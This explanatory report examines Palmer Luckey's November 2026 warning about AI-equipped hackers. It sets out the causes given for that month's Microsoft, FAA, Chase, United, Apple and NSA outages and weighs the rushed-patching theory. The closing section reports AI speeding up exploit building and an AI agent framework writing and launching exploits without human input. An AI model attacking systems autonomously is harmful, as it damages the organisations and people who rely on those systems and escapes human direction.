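# Palmer Luckey's November 2026 warning that AI-equipped hackers are outpacing US defenses

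## What Luckey said, and who he is

Palmer Luckey is an American entrepreneur who co-founded Anduril Industries, which makes drones, other autonomous weapons and the software that runs them. On 18 November 2026 he gave an on-stage interview at the New York Times DealBook Summit, an annual conference in New York for people from business, finance and politics. He said artificial intelligence (AI) was helping attackers create ways into old computer systems faster than those systems could adapt. He also said the public would soon "find out what's going on" and that everyone should keep three days of water and food at home.

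When Luckey gave his warning, large American computer systems had been failing for six days, and people wanted to know why. In another week, they might have taken it as a weapons maker's pessimism.

### The day of the interview

El Diario de Sonora's *JD Vance cancela su aparición en Nueva York por emergentes fallos tecnológicos* (2026) reports that the trouble began on Thursday 12 November with Microsoft's Outlook email, then affected air traffic communications, payments at JPMorgan Chase and the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials said these were separate technical failures, not attacks.

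Vice President JD Vance was also due to appear on the DealBook stage but did not come. Andrew Ross Sorkin, the Times columnist who founded DealBook and interviewed Luckey, told the audience that the organizers had received a call 20 or 30 minutes earlier saying Vance had to stay in Washington for meetings. Sorkin mentioned the outages as he explained this. Castro (2026), in *JD Vance cancels NYC appearance as major outages hit US*, reported that Vance's office confirmed the reason, and cautioned that the cancellation did not by itself establish that officials saw a common cause.

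Vance's withdrawal from the on-stage appearance is weak evidence that the government knew something, though people understandably took it that way. Any White House would hold meetings about a run of failures in banking, aviation and intelligence, whatever the cause. A senior administration official told CNBC the same day that the government had a "great deal of confidence" that the failures had separate causes. The Daily Beast's *Vance Abruptly Chickens Out of On-Stage Grilling About Chaos* pointed to a more ordinary benefit for Vance, who avoided questions about the midterm elections his party had just lost.

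Vance had also played down the danger that week. IBTimes UK's *JD Vance Says 'No Crisis' Is Coming* reports that when the Fox News host Laura Ingraham asked him whether Americans should prepare, he said friends had asked him about bunkers and stockpiles of food and water, and his answer was no. Luckey, the founder of an arms company, recommended a small stockpile within days of Vance's remarks.

### The terms

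Luckey's argument depends on a few computer security terms, and a hotel's electronic door locks can illustrate most of them. Suppose the manufacturer made a mistake that lets someone open any door by holding a strong magnet at the right spot. The mistake is a *vulnerability*, or flaw, which is an error in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. The magnet and the knowledge of where to hold it together form an *exploit*, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to break into or disrupt a system. When the manufacturer sends out corrected software for the locks, that is a *patch*, a change to software that removes a vulnerability or other fault. If burglars are already using magnets before any patch exists, the flaw is a *zero-day*.

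A *legacy system* is old hardware or software, still in use, that is hard to update, test or replace. In the hotel, it would be a set of thirty-year-old locks whose maker has gone out of business, and the hotel would have to close a floor at a time to change them. An *AI agent* is an AI model that plans a series of actions and carries them out with software tools, under little human direction. In the hotel, it would be a machine that works out where the magnet goes and then tries every door.

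Shortly before Luckey spoke, on 21 October 2026, researchers disclosed PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. TechRadar's *‘It’s time to start running’* reported that Amazon had seen an exploit attempt four days before the disclosure, and that the head of the internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the patch. Because these attempts came before the patch, the flaws were zero-days.

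Confusing vulnerabilities with exploits changes what Luckey said. IBTimes UK's *Palmer Luckey Warns AI Hackers Are Outrunning US Defences* reports that he spoke of AI tools "allowing for the creation of various exploits". He meant that AI helps people use flaws in software, many of which may have been there for years. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul, in *Sfatul cofondatorului Anduril pentru eventuale situații de criză*, translated "exploits" as vulnerabilities, which would mean that AI adds new flaws to software.

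### Five claims

According to Technopolis News' *Palmer Luckey doesn't deny he's a doomsday prepper* (2026), Sorkin brought up remarks Luckey had made backstage about a possible cyber war and asked how worried people should be. Luckey said it "depends on how well prepared you are", and over the next few answers he made five claims that need different kinds of evidence.

Luckey's central claim is that attackers are "very fast-moving" and quick to take up new technology, while the owners of "old, outdated systems" cannot take it up as quickly as engineers develop it. He said the country was seeing "the natural effects of a lot of these advanced AI tools", and that people who say everything can be hacked "are right, for now". Both speeds can be measured, by how long attackers need to turn a flaw into an exploit and how long the owners of legacy systems need to install a patch. His claim leaves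 open the possibility that a modern, well-run system could keep up.

Luckey said American adversaries use the gap for money and for strategic purposes, and he singled out organizations in North Korea as the ones making money from it. The financial claim is easier to check than the strategic one, because thefts leave victims and missing money. A foreign service that breaks into a network to prepare for a future war has every reason to leave no trace, and Luckey gave no example of such a break-in.

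The line that spread online was Luckey's promise that "you guys" would "find out what's going on soon enough". The room laughed when he added that anonymous posters on the web forum 4chan were about 12 hours ahead of the mainstream media on the story. Mark (2026) wrote in *Palmer Luckey warns Americans they will “find out what's going on soon enough”*, a post on the Investment Watch Blog, that Luckey then pointed out that PlayStation was down as well. Hartley (2026), in *Gamers Revolt as PlayStation Outage Hits Hours Before GTA 6 Release*, covered the outage that afternoon, on the eve of the release of one of the most anticipated video games in years.

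This prediction is nearly useless. It has no date and no content, so almost any bad news in the following months would seem to confirm it. The 4chan remark has a similar problem. Anonymous users post many theories about any big event, and some will turn out to be early and right. Luckey did not say which theory he had in mind.

Luckey was more hopeful about the long run, which many retellings left out. He expected the advantage to go eventually to whoever is "most effectively using AI for defense". Taken literally, this is nearly a truism, but it implies a belief that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers, which would limit the danger to a transition period. That explains his urgency in telling defenders "it's time to start running".

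Luckey ended with advice for households. He said everyone should have three days of water and dry food, and people on prescription medicine should refill it while they still have 72 hours' worth left. According to Adevărul and Mark, he reasoned that the United States is very resilient if it has about three days to bring everything back, but that nobody can restore some systems in 10, 12 or 24 hours. He complained that schools used to teach this and that people now treat anyone who remembers it "like a nut".

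Sorkin asked Luckey whether he was a prepper, someone who prepares for the collapse of ordinary services. Luckey replied that he owned a missile base 200 feet underground, but said it would be a bad place to sit out an apocalypse because everyone knows where such bases are. Technopolis News noted that acquaintances were already describing him as a prepper in 2017, and that one of his several old bases houses his video game collection. Since he has held these views for at least nine years, he would probably have recommended three days of water even if nothing unusual had happened, so the recommendation is poor evidence that he had learned something alarming.

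### What he did not say

The word "outrunning" comes from the headline at IBTimes UK and the line under the headline at TechRadar, and does not appear in Luckey's quoted remarks. In those remarks, he talked about old systems and did not say that hackers were beating "US defences" in general, many of which are not old.

It is unclear whether Luckey was calling the outages attacks. TechRadar noted that he cited no specific incidents and, in the reported remarks, did not say the outages were attacks. Two foreign outlets went further, with different accounts of what he meant. The Chinese technology site IT之家 wrote that he connected the outages with the growth of AI-driven attack capability, but added that no evidence showed attacks had caused them. Adevărul wrote that he suggested the problems might come from rushed updates, as organizations tried to protect old systems against attackers who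 now have AI.

In his sentence about "natural effects", Luckey may have meant that AI-built exploits had knocked out the systems, which would contradict every official who spoke about the outages that week. Or he may have meant that fear of such exploits had pushed engineers into rushed repairs. That would be close to the view of Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who had suggested that Tuesday that the outages might come from legitimate efforts to secure systems. Luckey's hint about finding out "soon enough" suggests he meant the first, but he did not elaborate.

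All of these phrases come from press transcriptions, which are not perfectly reliable. Townhall's *NYT Columnist Thought He Had a Tough Question for This Military Tech Executive* (2026) printed one of his answers twice, with a sentence in the middle ending "never listen to them" in one version and "never talk to them" in the other. IBTimes UK and TechRadar agree on the key words of the speed mismatch, the "soon enough" line and the remark about AI for defense. Only the blog reports the PlayStation aside. *Palmer Luckey at DealBook* (Stanciuc, 2026) links to a recording on YouTube.

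### Luckey, Anduril and Project Meridian

Luckey first became known for founding Oculus VR, a maker of virtual reality headsets that Facebook bought in 2014 for about $2 billion. In 2016 he gave $9,000 to a group that supported Donald Trump and ran advertisements against Hillary Clinton. Colleagues at Facebook objected, and he left in 2017. He told Sorkin that he still had not let it go, according to IT之家.

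Luckey's next company, Anduril, makes autonomous machines such as drones and submersibles. It has grown very quickly. Investors valued it at $61 billion in March 2026, and reports of the DealBook interview put the figure at $90 billion.

Anduril's chief executive is Brian Schimpf, not Luckey, although TechRadar called Luckey "Anduril CEO" in its headline on the warning. The site had made the same mistake in June in *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), which presented his line about there being no moral high ground in inferior technology. *Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf says economic warfare is the ‘new normal’ for military conflicts* (Lazarus, 2026) covered Schimpf at a conference that same month.

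Luckey also has a role inside government. He leads Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future weapons and battlefields, with Elon Musk and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who announced the study, said its task was to identify "the domains that we must conquer, and capabilities we must master", Military Times reported. The findings are due by 28 January 2027. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the government, runs the work. The group met at Cheyenne Mountain, a military bunker complex in Colorado, the day before the DealBook interview.

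The best reason to listen to Luckey is that he talks to people who see classified material, and his company, Anduril, has worked in Ukraine since the second day of the war, by his own account. Anduril also has some standing in cybersecurity through a partnership with the consulting firm Booz Allen to run cyber capabilities on Anduril's Menace hardware.

The access may be less relevant than it looks, though. Stanciuc reported that Meridian is studying what war could look like in 2050, including weather control. A day spent on that would not obviously teach anyone why a bank's software had failed on Monday, and no account of the interview mentions a briefing on the outages. Luckey works mostly on weapons, but his central claim depends on a different skill, maintaining the ageing networks of banks and airlines.

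Anduril sells AI-driven defense systems built around its Lattice software, and it stands to gain if governments conclude that they must buy such systems quickly. TechRadar remarked that "the side most effectively using AI for defense" is a fair description of the company's sales pitch. Luckey joined a Pentagon weapons initiative only days before the Navy awarded Anduril a contract that could reach $2.9 billion. The timing shows how close Anduril is to its buyer, though not that one event led to the other.

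Sorkin put a version of this objection to him, reading out a comment by Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who used to lead civilian harm assessment at a Pentagon center. Bryant described Project Meridian as a sign of "decay and oligarchy" and of people openly buying influence. Luckey answered that presidents have asked industry for advice since the Second World War and that officials know the advisers have a stake. RedState (2026) and Townhall both printed his answer with approval. He thought the criticism was partisan, and said that nobody would put the same question to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who also sat on a Pentagon advisory board. But he accepted the basic point, saying that because "Palmer makes weapons", it was reasonable to take his words "with a pinch of salt".

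He was talking about advisory boards there, but the same allowance suits his warning about hackers. Some of his claims need it more than others. Other people have measured how fast attackers build exploits and how slowly organizations patch, and investigators have traced what North Korean hackers stole, so readers can judge those claims without relying on him. Anduril earns nothing when people store three days of water. But only Luckey's own word supports his hint that the public would soon find out.

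## What caused the November 2026 outages

By early December 2026, the public knew a good deal about the outages that occurred around the time of Luckey's interview. Microsoft had issued a final report on its outage, and the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had told Congress how work on a single router led to the grounding of the country's flights. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had explained much less. United Airlines had said little more than that it saw no sign of a cybersecurity problem.

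### Microsoft 365, 12 and 13 November

Many companies subscribe to Microsoft 365 for email, video meetings and documents. At 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November, late morning in New York, customers around the world began to lose access to their mailboxes. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, until 16:10 UTC on Friday, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), which summarizes Microsoft's final report of 20 November. Microsoft declared the incident over at 04:15 UTC on Saturday, about 36 hours after it began, once engineers had cleared a backlog of email.

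A faulty fix that Microsoft installed in July caused the outages. The fix was for its gateway servers, which receive each user's connection and pass it to the right service. A server works on many tasks at once, and when several need the same data, a "lock" lets one use it while the others wait. Under heavy load, the fix made tasks pile up behind a lock until the server ran out of processing power and memory.

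The pile-up was worse on newer machines. They have more cores, the parts of a processor that each handle a separate task, so more tasks reach the lock at once. Charles Lamanna, the executive who publicly explained the failure, wrote that Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores (post reproduced in part in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026). The fix therefore passed its tests. Microsoft rolled it out worldwide over several weeks, and it ran for more than three months without trouble.

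In November, two fairly ordinary events made the servers busier. Microsoft keeps two separate gateway systems so that one can take over traffic from the other. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams, the meetings and chat service, moved onto the gateway that also carries email. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service because of an unrelated problem the day before. If the remaining servers shared the work evenly, each had about 16% more to do. Lamanna said there was enough spare capacity to absorb that increase on its own, without the added Teams traffic. At the busiest time of the American day, servers began to trigger the July defect and stop responding.

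Automatic rerouting then turned a partial failure into a nearly complete one. When a server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic system sends its users to another server. That works well if the first server has a broken part, but here all the servers had the same defect, and each received more traffic as others failed. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. If all the traffic had gone to the remaining fifth, each server would have received about five times its normal load.

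Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as soon as engineers brought them back, Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a bad change also did not work quickly on one that was months old, so engineers had to write an update that returned the code to its earlier state.

This account involves neither an attacker nor AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, ruled out both as causes of his company's outage in an interview on 22 November, published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). Patching played a part only if the term includes any fix for a software fault, such as the July one. Lamanna did not describe that fix as a security patch, and it was hardly rushed, since it took weeks to roll out.

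Microsoft changed its explanation. In an earlier statement quoted by Mother Jones, the company blamed a problem during a network capacity upgrade, and some accounts still repeat this. The later explanation deserves more trust because it is much more detailed and includes an embarrassing admission that Microsoft had tested on the wrong machines, which a company inventing a cover story would probably leave out.

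### The FAA, 13 November

The air traffic failure began when a contractor, L3Harris, visited a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris owns and operates the telecommunications network that the FAA uses, and has been moving it from old copper wires to fiber-optic lines. The network's routers relay radio signals between controllers and the antennas that communicate with aircraft, according to KSL.

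FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that an L3Harris technician had first tried to install a new router in El Dorado on 21 October, failed, and stopped work, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The technician came back on Friday 13 November and had trouble again. He did not know that a fault in the main fiber-optic line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. He "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said, and the router began flooding the network with messages over a backup copper line.

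The FAA measured roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That rate is modest for the modern internet, but it was enough to disrupt the FAA's older equipment. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, controllers at 17 of the 22 en route centers, the regional facilities that direct planes at high altitude, began to have intermittent trouble with radar and radio. The trouble affected both their main and backup lines, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

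Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop, which keeps planes from taking off. Planes already in the air continued to land safely. A second router, at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, was also malfunctioning. L3Harris had installed it a few weeks earlier. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA then switched off the suspect function on more than 60 other routers of the same make and paused new installations.

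Bedford said he was surprised that one device in a remote place could do this, but the failure closely resembled Microsoft's. Microsoft's rerouting and the FAA's copper line were both meant to keep a service running when something broke, and both spread the problem.

Reports of the ground stop's length range from four hours to five. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that instability spread at about 3:30 p.m. and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., about four and three-quarter hours later. The Department of Transportation's figure of about four hours probably counts from the order itself, which came some time after the first radio trouble. By either count, it was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

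The figures for cancelled flights differ more. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations and cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. The Straits Times' *United Airlines says technology outage that delayed departures has been resolved* cites a figure of more than 18,100 from the aviation data company Cirium, but that covers three days and includes flights that had not left within three hours of their scheduled time. The highest figure, over 20,000, is attributed to the Wall Street Journal in *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT that does not define the figure. The FAA's count is the best available for cancellations alone, but it probably overstates the damage the router did.

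### Who is to blame for the router

Three parties with money or reputation at stake have explained the router's failure differently. Bedford blamed a bad installation on a faulty line. In a statement the evening before Bedford testified, L3Harris blamed an "incompatibility" between two types of router, which it said a recent switch from copper to fiber had made worse. It asked the manufacturer, Juniper Networks, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), for a software change as a permanent fix. Juniper replied that the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer".

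Duffy sided with the manufacturer. "This was our vendor's error," he told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December, referring to L3Harris, and he said the router itself was sound. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* noted that his account differed slightly from Bedford's. Duffy stressed that L3Harris had configured the router in a way that sent data in a loop, while Bedford stressed the flawed line beneath it. Bedford also conceded that the episode had exposed a design flaw, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

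AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reported that Senator Maria Cantwell asked at that hearing why this installation brought down the network when 68 earlier ones had not. Bedford's explanation of a faulty fiber line fits Arkansas well, but it fits the Texas router less well, since none of the public accounts mentions a bad line there. L3Harris's explanation of incompatibility would cover both sites, but then more of the 68 earlier installations would probably have caused trouble. Perhaps both explanations are partly right, and the two router types work together until something unusual happens on the line.

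The logs from 13 November should help to settle the dispute over the cause, but Duffy said L3Harris had not handed them over. L3Harris said it had given the FAA full access and that officials began reading the logs at its headquarters the day after the failure. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate the company and to audit the FAA's supervision of it. When Senator Tammy Duckworth pressed him, he admitted that this supervision had been inadequate.

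Everyone in this dispute has a stake in how the failure is explained. L3Harris receives roughly $1 billion from the FAA to maintain the network. In 2009, a misconfigured router led to another FAA outage, which the inspector general traced to a technician at Harris, one of the two companies that later merged to form L3Harris. Duffy used the recent failure to argue for a much larger modernization budget. An attack would have given all of them an excuse, but none of them has suggested there was one. They agree that a newly installed router flooded the network and that older equipment could not cope. The work was related to replacing copper wire, and nobody has connected it with AI or an urgent security flaw.

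### Chase and United, 16 November

On Monday 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had trouble logging in, moving money and making payments. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why Are US Banks Reporting Outages?* (2026), the bank blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems", meaning equipment it runs itself, and said there was no evidence of a cyber cause. By evening, transactions were posting normally.

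Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and others reported problems on the same day, so it looked like the whole banking system had failed. Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* gives the bank's simpler explanation that a payment between two banks slows down if either of them is in trouble. A Bank of America customer who sent money to a Chase customer saw a delay and reasonably blamed Bank of America. The same thing happened on Zelle, a payment service that many banks share, although its own network kept working.

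The bank's explanation of a software bug leaves the source of the bug open. An FBI official told Fox Business that the trouble came from software Chase had released earlier that day, Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reported. Six days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that banks' security patches "may cause a glitch, which is what happened last week" (CBS News, *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Nov. 22, 2026*, 2026). He compared the experience to a sore arm after a vaccination.

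Bessent was in a position to know, because officials from the Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had called banks within minutes of the failure, according to an anonymous source in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026). But he was also trying to calm people who had been withdrawing cash, and his comparison to a vaccine was reassuring. The bank had not mentioned security patches. His account is more likely right than wrong, and it fits the FBI official's, since a software release can contain a security patch. The OCC plans a detailed review, which may settle the question if it publishes the findings.

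United's outage began the same day, shortly before 5 p.m. Eastern time. The airline could not give pilots the final weight of their aircraft, which they need for takeoff calculations, so planes waited on the ground or went back to the gate. A memo from the pilots' union described a company-wide outage of web-based applications.

The Straits Times, using a Reuters report, wrote that the delay lasted about an hour, while Boston 25 News' *United Airlines resolves brief system outage; flights resume* (2026) gives a duration of more than 90 minutes. The number of delayed flights rose from 645 shortly before 7 p.m. to 811 three hours later, as the early delays pushed back later departures.

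United saw no indication of a cybersecurity problem, and Duffy said the fault was not in the FAA's systems and he did not know the cause. United had grounded flights in August 2025 over a failure in the system that supplies data for its weight calculations, and Alaska Airlines had a similar problem in April 2024. An hour of trouble at one airline would usually be a minor story, but people linked this one to the other outages because it happened three days after the FAA's failure and on the same day as Chase's.

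### Apple and the NSA, 17 November

An Apple outage on Tuesday disrupted iCloud sign-ins for about four and a half hours, and the App Store, Apple Music and several other services for varying times. The company blamed an internal update and ruled out a cyberattack, but did not say which system it had updated or how the update caused the failure. IBTimes UK's *Apple Blames Internal Update After Outage Hits iCloud and Apple Pay* found no Apple Pay outage in the consumer status records, although many users reported trouble with the service and some headlines said it had gone down.

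The NSA's failure on the same day was the most alarming of the six and had the clearest connection to AI. NSANet, the agency's classified internal network, went offline. A recorded message told nonessential staff to arrive at staggered times, then to come in as usual, then to stay away until further notice. According to BolNews' *NSA Classified Network Down, Campus Restricted*, a former senior official told CNN that NSANet is a network of networks and that its loss was "alarming, but likely not crippling". NSANet was running again by Wednesday.

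The National Security Agency (NSA) reported a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox Business that the NSA had been installing patches for the PHP2Shell flaws and that some systems did not restart afterwards. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reported the same cause, citing several of its own sources. Researchers had found the PHP2Shell flaws with help from AI.

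The two explanations can both be true, because organizations often install patches during planned maintenance. The maintenance could have been scheduled in advance and included the PHP patches. Still, "routine" understates the urgency. On 21 October the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had told everyone to install these patches at once or take their systems offline until they could. Clayton dated the PHP problem to about ten days earlier, but the warning was almost four weeks old. He may have been referring to a later update.

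### Did rushed patches cause all of it?

By midday on 18 November, the day of Luckey's interview, one explanation had been offered for the whole week of outages. Jeff Stein of the Washington Sun had reported that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes were the cause, citing three people familiar with the private conversations. In this account, banks and agencies now run AI models on their own systems, the models find large numbers of flaws, and the owners hurry to patch them because attackers have similar tools. Applying so many patches at once reportedly overwhelmed the systems for a time. Stanciuc (2026) relayed the report in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* and noted that her outlet had not independently verified it.

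Senator Mark Warner made much the same argument on X, writing that AI was finding vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and that the pressure to patch them all at once put great strain on systems "that weren't built to handle that pace of change". Several security specialists told Vicens and Anand that hurried patching was a likely factor. One of them, Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security, said emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing.

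The evidence for this theory is different for each of the six failures it is meant to explain, though the theory is attractive and the general mechanism is real.

| Outage | Cause given | Who gives it | Attackers? | AI? | Urgent security patching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 Nov. | July defect, extra Teams traffic, missing capacity | Microsoft | No sign | No, says Microsoft | No sign; the July fix went out over weeks |
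| FAA, 13 Nov. | New router flooded the network | FAA, L3Harris and HPE, who dispute the blame | No sign | No sign | No; a change of hardware |
| Chase, 16 Nov. | Software bug, apparently from a release that day | Chase; an FBI official | No sign | Possibly, through patching | Yes, says Bessent; Chase has not |
| United, 16 Nov. | Unknown; pilots could not get aircraft weights | No one | No sign | Unknown | Unknown |
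| Apple, 17 Nov. | Internal update | Apple | No, says Apple | Unknown | Unknown |
| NSA, 17 Nov. | Systems did not restart after PHP patches | Clayton; the NSA cites only maintenance | No sign | Yes, in finding the flaws | Yes |

The theory fits the NSA's outage well and Chase's fairly well. It does not fit Microsoft's or the FAA's, which were the two biggest of the week. There is too little information to judge Apple's or United's, although an "internal update" could include security patches.

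The pattern makes sense given that bank executives and the NSA were the ones talking to Congress. The executives know why a bank's software failed and the NSA knows what happened to NSANet, but neither has special knowledge of Microsoft's gateway servers or a telecommunications site in Arkansas. The Washington Sun's sources may have accurately relayed what the executives and the NSA said, and both may have been right about their own systems. The mistake would be to apply their explanation to everything else that broke that week.

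Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check from the same day, was harsher. It rated the central claim misleading, and called it unproven that AI-driven patching had caused the wave or that officials had been franker in private than in public. It argued that the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict the report. This is right about the FAA but too strong about JPMorgan, whose "software bug" could have been a bad patch. For the NSA, the country's top intelligence official had already given the patching explanation on television the day before. Crosscheck's verdict that patching is unproven as the cause of the whole wave is better supported, and the FAA's December testimony has since strengthened it.

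Brad Smith gave a looser version of the theory. In the interview where he said that neither AI nor an attack had caused Microsoft's own outage, he attributed the wider wave in substantial part to "AI ripple effects". This is a little odd, since Microsoft's outage started the wave. He may have been thinking of the strain on engineers, who have far more patches to install than a year ago. That strain could have made all kinds of mistakes more likely, including some unrelated to patches. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the strain affected the people who worked on Microsoft's gateways or the router in El Dorado.

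Six failures of this size in six days is a lot, and the patching rush probably caused one or two of them. The others look like a coincidence. Large systems fail all the time, and after the first two failures journalists and the public were looking for more.

### The denials and the doubts

On 17 November Clayton told CNBC that the failures were neither a cyberattack nor "a coordinated effort by a nation-state", the Los Angeles Times reported. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no evidence or reason to believe that malicious actors were behind the incidents, according to HeadTopics' *Wall Street and NSA Reveal Tech Outages*. He also told reporters that patches sometimes cause short-term disruption.

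The Washington Sun's report was consistent with these denials, although HeadTopics presented it as a secret truth that contradicted them. If rushed patches brought the systems down, attackers weren't the cause, and Rubio and Clayton had both mentioned patches in public.

The fullest denials came at a hearing of the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November. Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, reported that members of both parties feared foreign adversaries had secretly caused the outages. Clayton replied that the events were "not an orchestrated attack by a foreign malign actor", which does not rule out domestic criminals. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was "98 percent confident" that adversaries had not hacked the systems. FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia made the broadest statement, saying that his agents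 had worked on the investigations from the first day and that there was no indication of malicious cyber activity in any of the incidents.

Clayton also said he had no indication that the outages were related. A day earlier, he had blamed the run of failures on many organizations upgrading at the same time. Both statements can be true, because the upgrades could have made each outage more likely without one outage causing another.

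The lawmakers' suspicion was understandable, and the administration had helped create it. Duffy and Mullin had given varying explanations of the ground stop. Mullin had said on television that AI might be responsible, citing conversations with technology executives he did not name, but he told the committee something quite different. At the same hearing, he did not directly answer when asked whether cutting staff at CISA had been a mistake. The agency has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the administration.

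Officials who want to prevent a panic have a reason to deny an attack whether or not one took place, so their denials alone are weak evidence. When they testified, the FAA still did not know why its router had flooded the network, and nobody had explained United's failure. Their denials are more convincing now because the companies and the FAA have since given detailed explanations that do not depend on trusting the intelligence agencies.

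### "Soon enough"

Luckey told his audience they would "find out what's going on soon enough", but much of it was already public. Microsoft had sent customers its first report three days earlier, and Lamanna had posted a summary. The day before the interview, Clayton had tied the NSA's outage to PHP patches. Stanciuc's article on the Washington Sun report appeared just after noon New York time on the day of the interview. If well-placed friends had told Luckey that AI-found flaws were causing a frantic and sometimes clumsy rush to patch, they were partly right, and the same information was in that day's news.

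The disclosures over the next two weeks were mostly mundane, and none pointed to an attacker. Microsoft replaced its preliminary report with a final one on 20 November. On 22 November, Bessent linked Chase's failure to security patches. L3Harris published its theory of incompatible routers on 30 November, and Bedford and Duffy gave their theories on 1 and 2 December.

There were real break-ins in the same period. At a House hearing in early December, lawmakers questioned bank regulators about an intrusion at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the part of the Treasury that tracks money laundering. The agency had taken some systems offline the week before, after an unauthorized user got into them. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reported that the CIA and the FBI had also suffered recent breaches. Nobody at the hearing is reported to have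 linked these three breaches to the November outages, though someone determined to credit Luckey could point to them and say that the public did find out.

A hidden attack is hard to disprove. The possibility is most open for United's outage, which has no public cause, and somewhat open for Apple's. For Microsoft and the FAA, there is very little left for an attacker to have done. An attacker would have had to plant the July defect or arrange a faulty fiber line in Arkansas, then rely on engineers to make the remaining mistakes. L3Harris and HPE also blame each other, not an attacker. As of early December, nothing on the public record supports the idea that attackers caused any of the six outages. If Luckey was hinting that they did, he was probably wrong.

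## How AI shortens the time from flaw to attack

Luckey could be right that AI lets attackers build exploits faster than old systems can adapt, even if he is wrong about the outages. The part about attackers is fairly easy to check, because security companies count flaws, exploits and break-ins, and there is an unusually full record of who did what and when in the case of the PHP2Shell flaws of October 2026.

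### The stages of an attack

To break in through a software flaw, an attacker first has to find one. Most flaws only make a program crash or misbehave, so the attacker then has to confirm that this one allows something worse, such as running commands on someone else's server. Next, the attacker has to build an exploit that works reliably on real systems, search the internet for systems that have the flaw, and use the exploit on them.

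Attackers can often exploit a flaw without having to discover it themselves, because comparing a program's old version with the patched one shows which part was faulty. Fixing a flaw therefore "sets a timer for its exploitation", as Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* describes it.

The clearest measured change is that people are finding flaws faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google's researchers attribute this largely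 to people usually pointing AI at sensitive software.

Nearly all of these discoveries came from people who report flaws to get them fixed. The doubling therefore gives attackers twice as many starting points, but it doesn't show that they are finding more flaws themselves.

The evidence on building exploits is good but less direct. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or 10.5 a month. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, so the use of flaws that were already public must have risen from two or three a month to about seven. The rise in zero-days was more than a third and accounts for about two-fifths of the total growth, so TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) was wrong to call it marginal.

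A possible explanation for the rest, according to Google's researchers, is that attackers are using AI to study patches and announcements and quickly turn them into exploits. But attackers with twice as many published flaws to choose from would probably use more of them even if they hadn't become any better at building exploits.

In October, attackers tampered with refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, though nobody has confirmed that they used AI. Researchers at the security company Claroty then built working exploits for the same systems with AI help in 28 minutes, for about $6 in AI costs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. On 17 November, the day before Luckey spoke, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google had caught an AI framework exploiting patched flaws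 without human input.

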